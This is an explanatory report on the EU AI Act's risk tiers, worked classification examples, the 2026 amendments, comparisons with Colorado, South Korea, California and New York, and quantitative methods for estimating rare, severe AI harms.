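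| High-risk, listed use (Annex III) | An intended use on the Act's list | Safety requirements and checks | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk, product (Annex I) | A safety role in a regulated product, such as a medical device | The same | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency (Article 50) | Conversation with people or generated content, among others | Disclosure | 2 August 2026 |
| Everything else | None of the above | No specific duties | – |

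Under the transparency rules, a chatbot must make clear that it is a machine, and a system that generates images, audio, video or text must mark its output as artificial in a form that software can detect. The Commission published guidelines on these duties 13 days before the duties took effect (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia*).

Most AI systems, such as spam filters, fall into the last row. Companies that make or use them only have to support their staff's understanding of AI, and since July 2026 the Act has stated that they need not guarantee any particular level of understanding.

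### Two routes to high risk

The European Commission's *Article 6* reproduces the legal test for both routes. On the product route, a system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that the EU laws in Annex I require an outside body to assess before sale. The Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. They reach manufacturers of Section B products, such as cars and aircraft, only through the laws for each sector.

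The second route covers uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Only specific uses within these areas count. In insurance, for example, the list covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, but not for car or home policies.

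A system on the list can still be exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. It must also meet at least one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or prepares for an assessment someone else will make. A system that profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as reliability or performance, is never exempt.

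### A CV-screening tool

Suppose a company sells a tool that reads job applications, scores each candidate against the job description and gives recruiters a shortlist. Assigning the tool to a risk tier takes five steps.

1. Is it an AI system? Yes, if it infers from data how to produce the scores. A script that only applies fixed rules written by people would probably not count, and nor would the averaging formula behind Australia's Robodebt scheme.
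2. Is it prohibited? No, although a version that inferred candidates' emotions from video interviews could fall under the ban on emotion recognition at work.
3. Is it part of a regulated product? No.
4. Is its purpose on the list? Yes, because the employment area includes recruitment and selection.
5. Is it exempt? No. Its scores influence who gets an interview, and it profiles the candidates.

The tool is therefore high-risk even though a recruiter can overrule it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat intended purpose as the deciding factor, so a provider (the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name) cannot avoid this classification by adding a human check.

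A similar tool can be exempt. The European Commission's examples for employment include software that extracts information from CVs into a database that recruiters can search. In the Commission's view, this software has no material effect on who gets the job. The distinction is narrow, since a recruiter who searches the database for one university also ends up with a shortlist.

The provider makes this judgment without prior approval, but it must write down its reasons and register the exempt system in an EU database. National authorities can ask for the reasons later.

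The test also leaves out how many employers use a tool. A program that one small firm uses is in the same tier as one that screens half of a country's job applicants, although a fault in the second could do far more harm.

### A general chatbot

A general chatbot has no single use, so its tier depends largely on how its provider describes it. In draft guidelines, the European Commission proposes treating a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude the listed uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them.

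On this reading, many of today's chatbots could be high-risk unless their providers set clear limits in both documentation and marketing. The Commission published the draft for consultation in May 2026, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

Now suppose the provider clearly rules out hiring, and an employer adapts the chatbot to rank applicants anyway. The employer has changed the system's purpose, so it takes on the duties of a provider in place of the original one. The original provider would normally still have to help with documents and technical access, but not if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

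A chatbot that isn't classed as high-risk must still meet the transparency rules. The tiers can overlap, so a high-risk chatbot must meet both the transparency rules and the high-risk rules.

The two examples may also have different supervisors. The Commission's AI Office supervises most chatbots developed by the company that built the underlying model, or by another company in the same group. If a start-up builds a CV tool on another company's model, a national authority normally supervises it.

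### What high-risk providers have to do

Before selling the CV tool, its provider must set up a process for finding and reducing risks, and test the tool for accuracy, robustness and security. The provider must also check the quality of its data and look for biases that could lead to discrimination, such as a preference for men in past hiring records. The tool must keep automatic logs, come with clear instructions and allow a person to oversee it. The provider also needs a quality management system and technical documents that show how the tool meets the requirements.

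The provider then carries out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the tool meets the requirements. The provider can do this itself for most listed uses, and only some biometric systems need an assessment by an outside body. After the sale, the provider has to monitor the tool and report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them.

An employer that uses the tool is a deployer and has fewer duties. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the tool. Breaking the rules for high-risk systems can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For prohibited practices the maximum is €35 million or 7%.

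### How the list can change

The Commission must review the list every year, and Article 7 lets it add or modify uses without a new law. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, a new use must fall within one of the eight areas and pose a risk at least equal to that of the systems already on the list.

The Commission could therefore add home insurance pricing, which probably counts as an essential private service, if it judged the risk high enough. It could not add a system that trades shares for a hedge fund, however much damage it might do, because trading is outside the eight areas. Parliament and the Council of member states would have to amend the Act to include it.

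The EU AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but it does not say how to combine the two. If the Commission simply multiplied them, it would be comparing uses by their average harm, which can hide rare disasters. Article 7 also leaves open whether a new use must be at least as risky as the least risky use on the high-risk list or as a typical one.

Article 7 gives the Commission eleven criteria but no weights for them. They include the following:

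- how widely people use the system, or are likely to
- how autonomously it acts, and whether a person can override it
- whether it has already caused harm
- how severe the harm could be and how many people it could affect
- how easily someone could reverse the outcome

Scale matters when the Commission revises the list, but not when a provider classifies its own system. The criterion on potential harm also lets the Commission add a use that has no recorded disasters.

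The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, provided the overall level of protection doesn't fall. Parliament and the Council can block any change to the list within three months, a period they can extend to six.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

A general-purpose model is a trained network on which developers can build many different systems, as OpenAI built ChatGPT on its GPT models. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) explains that the Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

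All providers of general-purpose models have some duties, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data, and providers of models with systemic risk have extra ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic calculations. A cluster of 10,000 chips that each completed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would reach that number in about 12 days.

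The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also put a smaller model in the class, based on criteria such as its capabilities and its number of users. The criterion of reach comes closer to measuring accumulation than any other test in the Act, which presumes a large impact on the EU market when a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

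Providers in this class must test their models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and cyberattacks. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers for breaking them since August 2026.

A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers the part that requires providers to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking risks. Following the code doesn't create a legal presumption that a provider complies with the law. Only official technical standards would do that, and the European Parliament reports that the Commission had not requested any for these models by October 2026.

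The computing threshold doesn't depend on how a model is used because a provider can't know in advance everything that others will build on it. The Act also defines systemic risk partly by the potential for harm to spread through the systems built on a model. Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but a provider can measure it before release without any record of losses.

### What changed in July 2026

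The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by 16 and 12 months respectively. It entered into force six days before the first deadline. The European Parliament had approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

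One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for them in 2023, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026.

Under the new dates, if a provider puts a CV tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties won't apply until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new copies of the same version. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Because of the delay, compulsory incident reports on high-risk systems will start no earlier than December 2027 and may leave out many older tools.

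The regulation also narrows the term "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems that serve only convenience, efficiency, automation or similar purposes unrelated to safety do not count. Software that shortens the wait for a lift is therefore not a safety component, unless its failure could endanger passengers.

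This exception may make the change smaller than it looks. But the exception mentions only health and safety, while the general definition also mentions property, so it is unclear how to classify software that optimises a furnace and could destroy expensive equipment without hurting anyone. The definition also affects the list of uses, which includes AI in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity only when it is a safety component.

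Machinery moved from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the EU AI Act, so the Act's requirements no longer apply to it directly. The Commission must write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028.

The regulation also added a ninth prohibited practice, which covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. This ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It applies to providers if their system is intended to produce such material, or if it can foreseeably and repeatedly do so without major technical changes and lacks reasonable safeguards. Users break the ban only if they use a system for this purpose.

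An image generator with many harmless uses can be illegal to sell because of what it is able to produce. High-risk classification instead depends on a system's intended purpose, which by definition excludes misuse.

### Laws in other places

The table compares the EU's approach with four other laws. Colorado's and New York's laws appear as their legislatures first passed them.

| Law | What it sorts by | Computing threshold | Threshold of catastrophic harm |
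|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Use, with a separate track for models | 10²⁵ operations | None |
| Colorado's AI Act (2024) | Use | None | None |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Use, with extra duties for the largest models | 10²⁶ operations | None |
| California's SB 53 | Computing power and the developer's revenue | 10²⁶ operations | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
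| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Computing power and training cost | 10²⁶ operations | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage |

Colorado's law, like the EU's list, classified systems by use. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, an important decision about someone's education, job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or access to government services. After failing to agree on changes, legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026.

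South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, sorts systems by both use and training compute. It has special rules for "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending. Separate safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

California's SB 53, which also took effect in January 2026, sorts developers by training compute and revenue rather than by how customers use their models. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. This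 definition determines what the plan must cover, not which developers need one.

New York's RAISE Act works similarly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and legislators agreed to amend it to follow California's law more closely. The numbers in the table are from the original bill, before those amendments.

Under California's definition, a large loss counts only if it comes from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. If a faulty update to a shared model stopped thousands of businesses from working and cost them $5 billion, roughly what the CrowdStrike outage cost large American companies, the loss would probably not count.

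## Do the risk tiers cover the uses where harm concentrates?

In May 2026, the European Commission published its first yearly review of the AI Act's lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses. About one in ten of the AI incidents it reviewed fell within the eight areas of the high-risk list, and about as many involved regulated products such as medical devices. These are shares of incidents, and nobody seems to have published the share of harm that falls in each tier. The largest known losses include cases both inside and outside the high-risk class.

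### The Commission's first review

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) draws on member states' views, a public consultation with 547 responses, and an analysis of 3,791 incidents that the OECD's monitor recorded from January 2024 to May 2025. It sorts the incidents into six groups but gives only rough shares, because the monitor's summaries are short and often omit the details needed to determine a system's legal class. The table combines two of the smaller groups.

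| Group | Rough share | Typical incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the Act, or sufficiently covered by other EU law | Almost half | Privacy violations, copyright disputes, military AI |
| Product route to high risk (Annex I) | 10% | Medical devices, self-driving vehicles |
| Transparency rules (Article 50), or hypothetical harm | 10% | Deepfakes without a label |
| Possibly prohibited (Article 5) | 20% | Emotion recognition at work, nude deepfakes, scams |
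| High-risk areas (Annex III) | 10% | Facial recognition by police, CV screening |

The Commission put about 30% under possible prohibited practices and high-risk areas combined, with roughly two thirds of that under prohibited practices. The 10% for transparency rules and hypothetical harm is the remainder after subtracting the other groups.

The 20% includes incidents that the Commission thought serious enough to consider for a new ban, so it is not a count of illegal systems. Similarly, the 10% for high-risk areas includes incidents that match an area but not a listed use. For example, cameras that detect traffic offences fall under law enforcement, but the Commission judged them less risky than the listed uses. The listed uses therefore account for less than a tenth of the incidents.

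The largest group combines incidents that other EU laws cover with incidents that fall outside EU law, such as those involving military AI. The Commission did not separate the two, so the figure doesn't show how many fall outside EU law.

### The gaps it flagged

The Commission looked for harmful uses that neither list clearly covers. The table shows the four most prominent.

| Use | Why the lists may not cover it | The Commission's response |
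|---|---|---|
| Intimate deepfakes | The bans on manipulation and exploitation don't apply | Analyse the gap further |
| Scams and financial fraud | Those bans apply only if the financial harm is significant | Watch how member states interpret "significant" |
| Political disinformation | It falls in the area of democratic processes but matches no listed use clearly | Clarify in guidelines |
| Companion and therapy chatbots | Most match no listed use | Monitor and collect evidence |

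An app that turns someone's photograph into a nude image does not manipulate that person into doing anything, so the Commission concluded that the existing bans did not cover it. Parliament and the Council have since added a ban on such apps. The existing bans might or might not cover a scam that took €50 from each of a million people, depending on how national authorities apply the test of significant harm.

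The concern about companion chatbots came from a member state and the consultation, not from the incident count. Some already fall under other rules. A chatbot that claims to treat a mental illness may be a medical device, and one that recognises emotions may be high-risk. But most are neither, even though people have filed lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots. If the Commission had relied on the database alone, it might have missed this gap in its review.

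Respondents also wanted the list to include car and home insurance, tenant screening, debt collection, and systems that keep infrastructure running without being safety components. The Commission promised to monitor these uses.

### Why the high-risk list stayed the same

The Commission thought it was too early to change the list. The high-risk duties had not taken effect, its guidelines on classification were unfinished, and national authorities had no cases to learn from. Many member states said they saw no need for changes yet, while about 20% of the consultation's respondents suggested new uses or areas.

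The review also considered only uses within the eight existing areas, because the Act doesn't require the Commission to review those areas until August 2028. Uses outside them probably won't be considered before then.

These are good reasons not to rewrite rules that haven't taken effect, but they don't show that the list covers rare, severe harm. One member state suggested adding systems that help authorities decide who may own a firearm or work with explosives. The Commission found little evidence that this use was risky enough and decided to keep watching it. But we should expect little evidence if mistakes are rare and occasionally catastrophic.

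The Commission also gave the absence of incidents as one reason not to add apps for independent study. Even if journalists reported every incident, 17 months without one would only rule out a rate above about two a year, at 95% confidence. This uncertainty hardly matters for study apps, because a single mistake is unlikely to do much damage, but it would matter for explosives permits.

Intimate deepfakes show how slowly the process can work even when harm is common. Negotiators finished the original Act before 2024, the Commission reported the gap in May 2026, and the ban took effect that December. Waiting for evidence is workable when thousands of small incidents provide it, but when harm is rare and very large, there may be no good evidence until a disaster has happened.

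The Act doesn't require the Commission to wait for recorded cases before adding a use to the high-risk class. But if the Commission often added uses without them, it would have to rely on speculation, and it would expand a class that many companies already consider too large.

### Why other counts differ

The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses a language model to assign a risk level under the Act to each case in the AI Incident Database. The table compares the initiative's results, including those in an earlier snapshot, the *Risk Classification Overview*, with the Commission's.

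| Count | Prohibited | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2024 to May 2025 | Up to 20% | Up to 20%, both routes together |
| MIT tracker, earlier snapshot | 3% | 35% |
| MIT tracker, current | 5% | 26% |

The Commission could place an incident outside the Act, but the MIT tool assigns every incident to one of four risk levels. Leaving out the incidents that the Commission placed outside the Act or under other laws raises the Commission's high-risk share from about 20% to almost 40%. The Commission's share for prohibited practices is higher than MIT's partly because it includes candidates for new bans.

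The two MIT snapshots are also hard to reconcile. In the earlier one, 426 incidents involving malicious actors made up 35% of the total, so the database held about 1,200 incidents, roughly 425 of them high-risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports 1,600 incidents, 26% of them high-risk, or about 415. The high-risk count therefore seems to have fallen slightly while the database grew by a third. New deepfake cases could lower the high-risk share but not the count, so the software has probably moved some older incidents to other classes.

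People also disagree about what counts as an AI incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) gives the AI Incident Database as an example of a broad definition, since it includes events that nearly caused harm. The AI Act's term "serious incident" is much narrower and covers events such as deaths, serious damage to property and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure.

People can disagree even when they answer the same question about an incident. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), several people judged whether incidents matched a given description. Their average agreement was 0.56 for injuries from autonomous vehicles and 0.68 for chatbots, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Legal classes are probably harder to judge than injuries.

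RiskNet, the largest dataset, also has risk levels, but Zhang and colleagues show the split between them only in a chart. They warn that the labels are not legal judgments. Their software's labels also often differed from those of experts, so a precise percentage for each tier would mean little.

### What ten large events can show

Even perfect labels would not show whether the tiers cover the uses where harm concentrates. In a database of 1,000 incidents whose sizes follow a Pareto law with a tail index of 1.2, the ten largest would account for nearly half of all the harm. Suppose a tier contains 30% of the incidents, about the share that MIT's tool puts in the prohibited and high-risk classes together, and that large incidents are as likely as small ones to fall in it.

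On average, the tier would contain three of the ten largest incidents. The chance that it contains at most one is:

0.7¹⁰ + 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.15

The table repeats the calculation for smaller tiers. The 10% row corresponds to the Commission's figure for the high-risk areas, and the 20% row adds its figure for regulated products.

| Tier's share of incidents | Chance it contains none of the ten largest | At most one | Five or more |
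|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 74% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 11% | 38% | 3% |
| 30% | 3% | 15% | 15% |

A tier with 30% of incidents is as likely to contain five or more of the ten largest as to contain one or none, so its share of incidents is a poor predictor of its share of the harm.

Lawmakers presumably hoped the high-risk tier would contain more than its share of the largest incidents, but ten events are too few to test this. Even if the tier contained half of all very large incidents instead of 30%, there would be a 17% chance that three or fewer of the ten would fall in it. Reliably distinguishing a 50% share from a 30% share would take about 45 large events.

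Incident counts also don't reflect how much people use each kind of system. If hiring tools and image generators each cause 100 incidents a year, but people use image generators 50 times as often, each use of a hiring tool is 50 times as likely to cause an incident. Regulators would need both incident counts and usage figures to decide where stricter rules would help most.

The Act's mandatory incident reports will not solve this problem either. Only providers of high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models have to file them. Official records will therefore contain many high-risk cases and few from other uses, which could make the high-risk list look better targeted than it is.

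### Severity by tier

A table of severity by tier would be more useful than these counts, and the data for one already exist. Giudici and colleagues used an MIT export that gives each incident a risk level under the Act and a set of severity ratings, but they did not compare the two. The MIT AI Risk Initiative publishes separate charts of risk level and severity and lets users combine filters, but it has not published a table combining the two.

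Such a table would be easy to make but would support only weak conclusions. Very few incidents have the top rating for direct financial harm, and a language model assigned both the harm ratings and the risk tiers. A model that reads about a serious injury may be more likely to label the system high-risk, which would make the tiers look better at predicting harm than they are.

As another rough check, the next table applies the Act's categories to five known large losses, as if each had happened in the EU with all the Act's rules in force.

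| Event | Size | Likely treatment under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | $5.4 billion or more | None, since the fault did not involve AI; a similar AI security tool would probably not be on the high-risk list |
| Robodebt, 2015–2019 | A$1.7 billion | Probably none, since it used a simple formula; an AI system with the same purpose would be high-risk |
| Meta's settlement with Texas, 2024 | $1.4 billion | Possibly high-risk, as biometric identification |
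| Verdict against Tesla, 2025 | $243 million | High-risk product, but EU vehicle law sets the requirements |
| Hong Kong deepfake fraud, 2024 | $25 million | Transparency rules for the tool, and possibly a ban if its provider intended it for fraud |

The Act's high-risk duties, which require accuracy tests and a person who can intervene, would probably have helped most with an AI version of Robodebt. They would have helped less with Meta, whose main fault was not asking for consent, which is a matter for data protection law. The comparison is only illustrative, and two of the five cases did not involve AI as the Act defines it.

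### Judging uses in the abstract

Critics of the tiers can object that lawmakers judged whole categories of use without measuring the harm each one causes. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the Commission has never presented a specific method for calculating risk, either in its 2021 impact assessment or in later guidelines.

A risk estimate depends on what the probability refers to, such as a single conversation or a year of use. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in a million. A company with 1,000 conversations a year has about a 0.1% chance of one such case that year, while a company with 10 million should expect about ten. Both could truthfully report a risk of one in a million per conversation.

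Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a company chooses whichever interpretation puts its system in a lower class. A company could also collect little data and then put the probability of a harm it has never observed at zero. When harm is heavy-tailed, even an honest company can make this mistake.

Multiplying probability by severity can also push a possible disaster down the ranking. Suppose one use has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing €10 billion of harm, while another causes €2 million of harm every year through small errors. The first has an expected harm of €1 million a year, so it would rank below the second.

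Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act avoids this by considering severity first. Lawmakers listed uses that could do severe harm, and probability comes in later, for instance when a provider claims an exemption because its system poses no significant risk. This is a strong defence of the tiers, since nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a disaster that hasn't happened.

But severity can mean the harm to one person or the total harm to everyone affected. Most of the listed uses involve decisions that can seriously harm one person, such as firing them or refusing them a benefit. A small error that affects millions of people at once can do more total harm, and a list of severe individual decisions may leave out the uses where such errors happen.

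### Tools without a fixed use

The high-risk list works best for systems with one clear purpose. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* used a language model and human reviewers to classify 628 German AI start-ups by their riskiest use. Of these, 69 could not be classified, either because information was missing or because the class depended on how customers used the product. Software that predicts when machines need repair, for example, may be lower-risk in a factory but high-risk in a wind turbine.

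Misuse is a bigger problem. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Timeline*, the tracker's software labels about half of all incidents as intentional, and about half involve systems that generate video, voices or images. Someone can use a voice generator to impersonate a company's finance chief, but its provider usually doesn't intend that, so its intended purpose does not make it high-risk. In the German study, 13% of the 111 generative AI start-ups were high-risk, compared with 25% of all the start-ups the researchers could classify.

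The EU could not fix this by classifying tools according to every possible misuse, because almost any general tool would then be high-risk. Instead, the Act has transparency rules for synthetic content, which applied to 59% of the generative AI start-ups, and bans on a few practices. The transparency rules help honest users and platforms recognise synthetic content, but a criminal can use a tool that doesn't label its output.

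One member state proposed banning AI systems intended to create or spread malicious software that could harm critical infrastructure. The Commission replied that existing EU laws on cybersecurity and attacks on information systems seemed sufficient. Criminal law covers such attacks, but it mostly works by punishing people afterwards, which may not deter attackers who want to cause as much damage as possible.

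### Are losses the right test?

Defenders of the tiers can argue that the high-risk list was never meant to identify the largest losses. The Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights, and financial loss is a poor measure of harm to rights. The Commission reviewed incidents in which an algorithm wrongly flagged housing benefit recipients for fraud. Someone investigated unnecessarily may lose little money but still be treated unfairly.

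This is a good reason not to judge the list by financial losses alone, but the number of people affected matters for rights too. Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. If a system did the same to a million people, similar compensation would total €400 million. A law that protects rights should therefore also account for rare cases in which one system harms very large numbers of people.

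A second defence is that other laws deal with the remaining harm. Data protection, copyright, consumer and product safety laws cover many of the incidents the Commission set aside, and they tend to suit their fields better than a general AI law could. But they mostly address one kind of harm or one company at a time, and it isn't clear which of them would prevent a single faulty model from harming customers in many industries on the same day.

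The Act's rules can't explain the low number of high-risk incidents in the Commission's figures. Its high-risk duties still haven't started, its first bans applied only from February 2025, and many of the incidents happened outside Europe. Older rules for medicine, vehicles and employment may have prevented some harm, but the incident data can't be used to measure how much. A low count therefore doesn't show that strict rules are unnecessary. Commercial aviation, for example, has few fatal accidents partly because its safety rules are strict.

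Deterrence will become more plausible after December 2027. If incidents in the high-risk class then fall, regulators will have to work out whether the duties prevented them, companies stopped offering the tools, or journalists lost interest. A comparison with similar tools outside the EU would help.

### Too many systems in the high-risk class?

Many companies and some lawyers make the opposite complaint, that the high-risk class is too broad. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act regulates too heavily and demands too much of high-risk systems. On this view, the July 2026 amendments mostly postponed the underlying problem without fixing it.

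The German start-up study is the main evidence. Of the 559 classifiable start-ups, 142 (25%) were high-risk, 147 (26%) had only transparency duties, and 270 (48%) were low-risk. None was developing a prohibited system. In 2021, the Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk.

The study counted companies and the Commission estimated applications, so their figures measure different things. The 628 start-ups had 2,451 uses, or about four each, and one high-risk use was enough to make the whole company high-risk. If each use had the same independent chance of being high-risk, a chance of about 7%, which is within the Commission's range, would put 25% of companies in the class. The true share of high-risk uses is probably higher than 7%, since companies tend to specialise and each company's uses resemble one another.

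The study did not apply the Act's exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, so it probably overstates the number of high-risk companies. It also predates the Commission's draft guidelines on classification.

The cost to small companies is still a concern. A study for the Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that a company with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 on compliance for one product in the first year. The Act offers small companies simpler documentation and lower fees, but it is unclear how much money these will save them.

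A start-up that sells CV software to five small firms could face much of this cost, while a company that uses AI to price home insurance for millions of households has no high-risk duties. The high-risk class can therefore be too broad and still miss systems that could cause great harm.

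## How can the tail of AI harm be estimated without a loss record?

Regulators can't find the most dangerous uses of AI by counting incidents if the worst cases haven't happened yet. Nuclear engineers and terrorism insurers face the same problem, and researchers are now adapting their methods to AI. These include borrowing loss data from a similar activity, breaking a disaster into steps, questioning experts, and estimating the losses from an imagined event. Each method relies on a guess, usually about the largest losses.

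### Borrowing losses from an older activity

A company that replaces its mechanical warehouse robots with AI-driven ones has no record of how the new robots fail, but it may have years of data on the old ones. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, suggests using the old distribution as a stand-in and adding a small probability of an extreme failure, because AI may fail in ways that simpler machines don't. The combined distribution is:

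F(x) = (1 − ε) × F_old(x) + ε × F_extreme(x)

F(x) is the chance that a loss is no larger than x, and ε is the share of failures that are extreme. The extreme losses follow a heavy-tailed distribution, such as the generalised Pareto.

Suppose an ordinary failure costs $1,000 on average and an extreme one costs $5 million. The table shows how the results depend on ε.

| ε | Expected loss per failure | Share of it from extreme failures | Chance that 1,000 failures include no extreme one |
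|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,500 | 33% | 90% |
| 0.1% | $6,000 | 83% | 37% |
| 1% | $51,000 | 98% | 0.004% |

Perrier leaves the choice of ε to experts, who could reasonably disagree about whether one failure in 100 or one in 10,000 is extreme. With everything else in the calculation the same, the expected loss differs by a factor of 34 between those two choices.

The average extreme loss is also a guess. If extreme losses follow a Pareto law with a minimum of $1 million, an average of $5 million implies a tail index α of 1.25. With ε at 0.1%, the expected loss is about $4,000 if α is 1.5 and $12,000 if α is 1.1. If α is 1 or below, the expected loss is infinite, however small ε is.

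Perrier recommends updating the distribution as data on the AI system arrive and testing whether the curve still fits. This works well for ordinary failures, which supply nearly all the data. After 1,000 failures without an extreme one, the company could be confident that ε is below 1%, but it would need about 3,000 to rule out a rate of 0.1% at 95% confidence and about 30,000 to rule out 0.01%. Until then, a curve could pass every test and still be badly wrong about the extremes.

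The method is more useful for finding the value of ε at which a decision changes. If the old robots' failures cost $1,500 on average and the new ones' ordinary failures cost $1,000, the new robots are the better choice only if ε is below about 1 in 10,000. The company still doesn't know ε, but it can now investigate whether ε is below that threshold.

A borrowed record can also leave out accumulation, because a mechanical fault usually stops one warehouse, while a bad software update could stop every warehouse that uses the same AI. Perrier's framework can represent failures that spread from one stage of a process to the next, but it requires an estimate of how strongly the stages are linked, and the old data may not help with that either.

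### Breaking an attack into steps

Nuclear engineers had to estimate the chance of a meltdown before one had happened at a commercial plant. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the standard approach to the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which split an accident into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities. Small failures, such as a stuck valve, happen often enough for engineers to measure how often they occur.

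The research organisation SaferAI has adapted this approach to AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple phishing to state espionage. For each kind, they estimate:

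expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They first estimate these four factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using police reports, security companies' data and case studies. They then ask how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a benchmark task of a given difficulty. Finally, they use a computer to draw thousands of values from the estimated ranges and combine them into a distribution for the total.

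Suppose 100 criminal groups each try 50 attacks a year. An attack requires five steps, each with a 60% chance of success, and a successful attack does $200,000 of damage. About 8% of attempts succeed, so the expected loss is $78 million a year. If AI raises the success rate of each step to 70%, the loss rises to $168 million. If it also raises the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage per successful attack by 20% each, the loss reaches $290 million, almost four times the original figure. Modest errors in estimating these factors can compound in the same way.

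The calculation also assumes that succeeding at one step doesn't make success at the others more likely. If the same skill decided all five steps, an attacker who passed the first would pass them all, so 60% of attempts would succeed and the expected loss would be $600 million. Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume independence and that this is rarely justified, since an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling these dependencies is laborious, because five factors have 10 pairs and ten have 45. Murray and colleagues reduce the problem by asking for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded.

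In seven of the nine scenarios, the modelled expected loss was higher with AI as of late 2025 than without it. The two exceptions, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies, may partly be artefacts of the estimation method. Language models supplied most of the estimates, and their ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than those for the world without AI. Cutting off a range's long upper tail lowers the average even if the typical attack is just as damaging.

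Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. There are also reasons to think that this kind of model understates the tail:

- The curves for quantities such as damage have a fixed maximum. Their average is (minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) / 6. With a minimum of $100,000, a most likely value of $500,000 and a maximum of $5 million, the average is $1.2 million. With a maximum of $50 million, it is $8.7 million. The average therefore depends mainly on the number that experts know least about.
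- The spread in the results shows uncertainty about the average year. It doesn't show how much worse than average a bad year could be.
- The choice of scenarios favoured attacks that have been common in the past. None of the nine is an attack on an AI model that many companies share.

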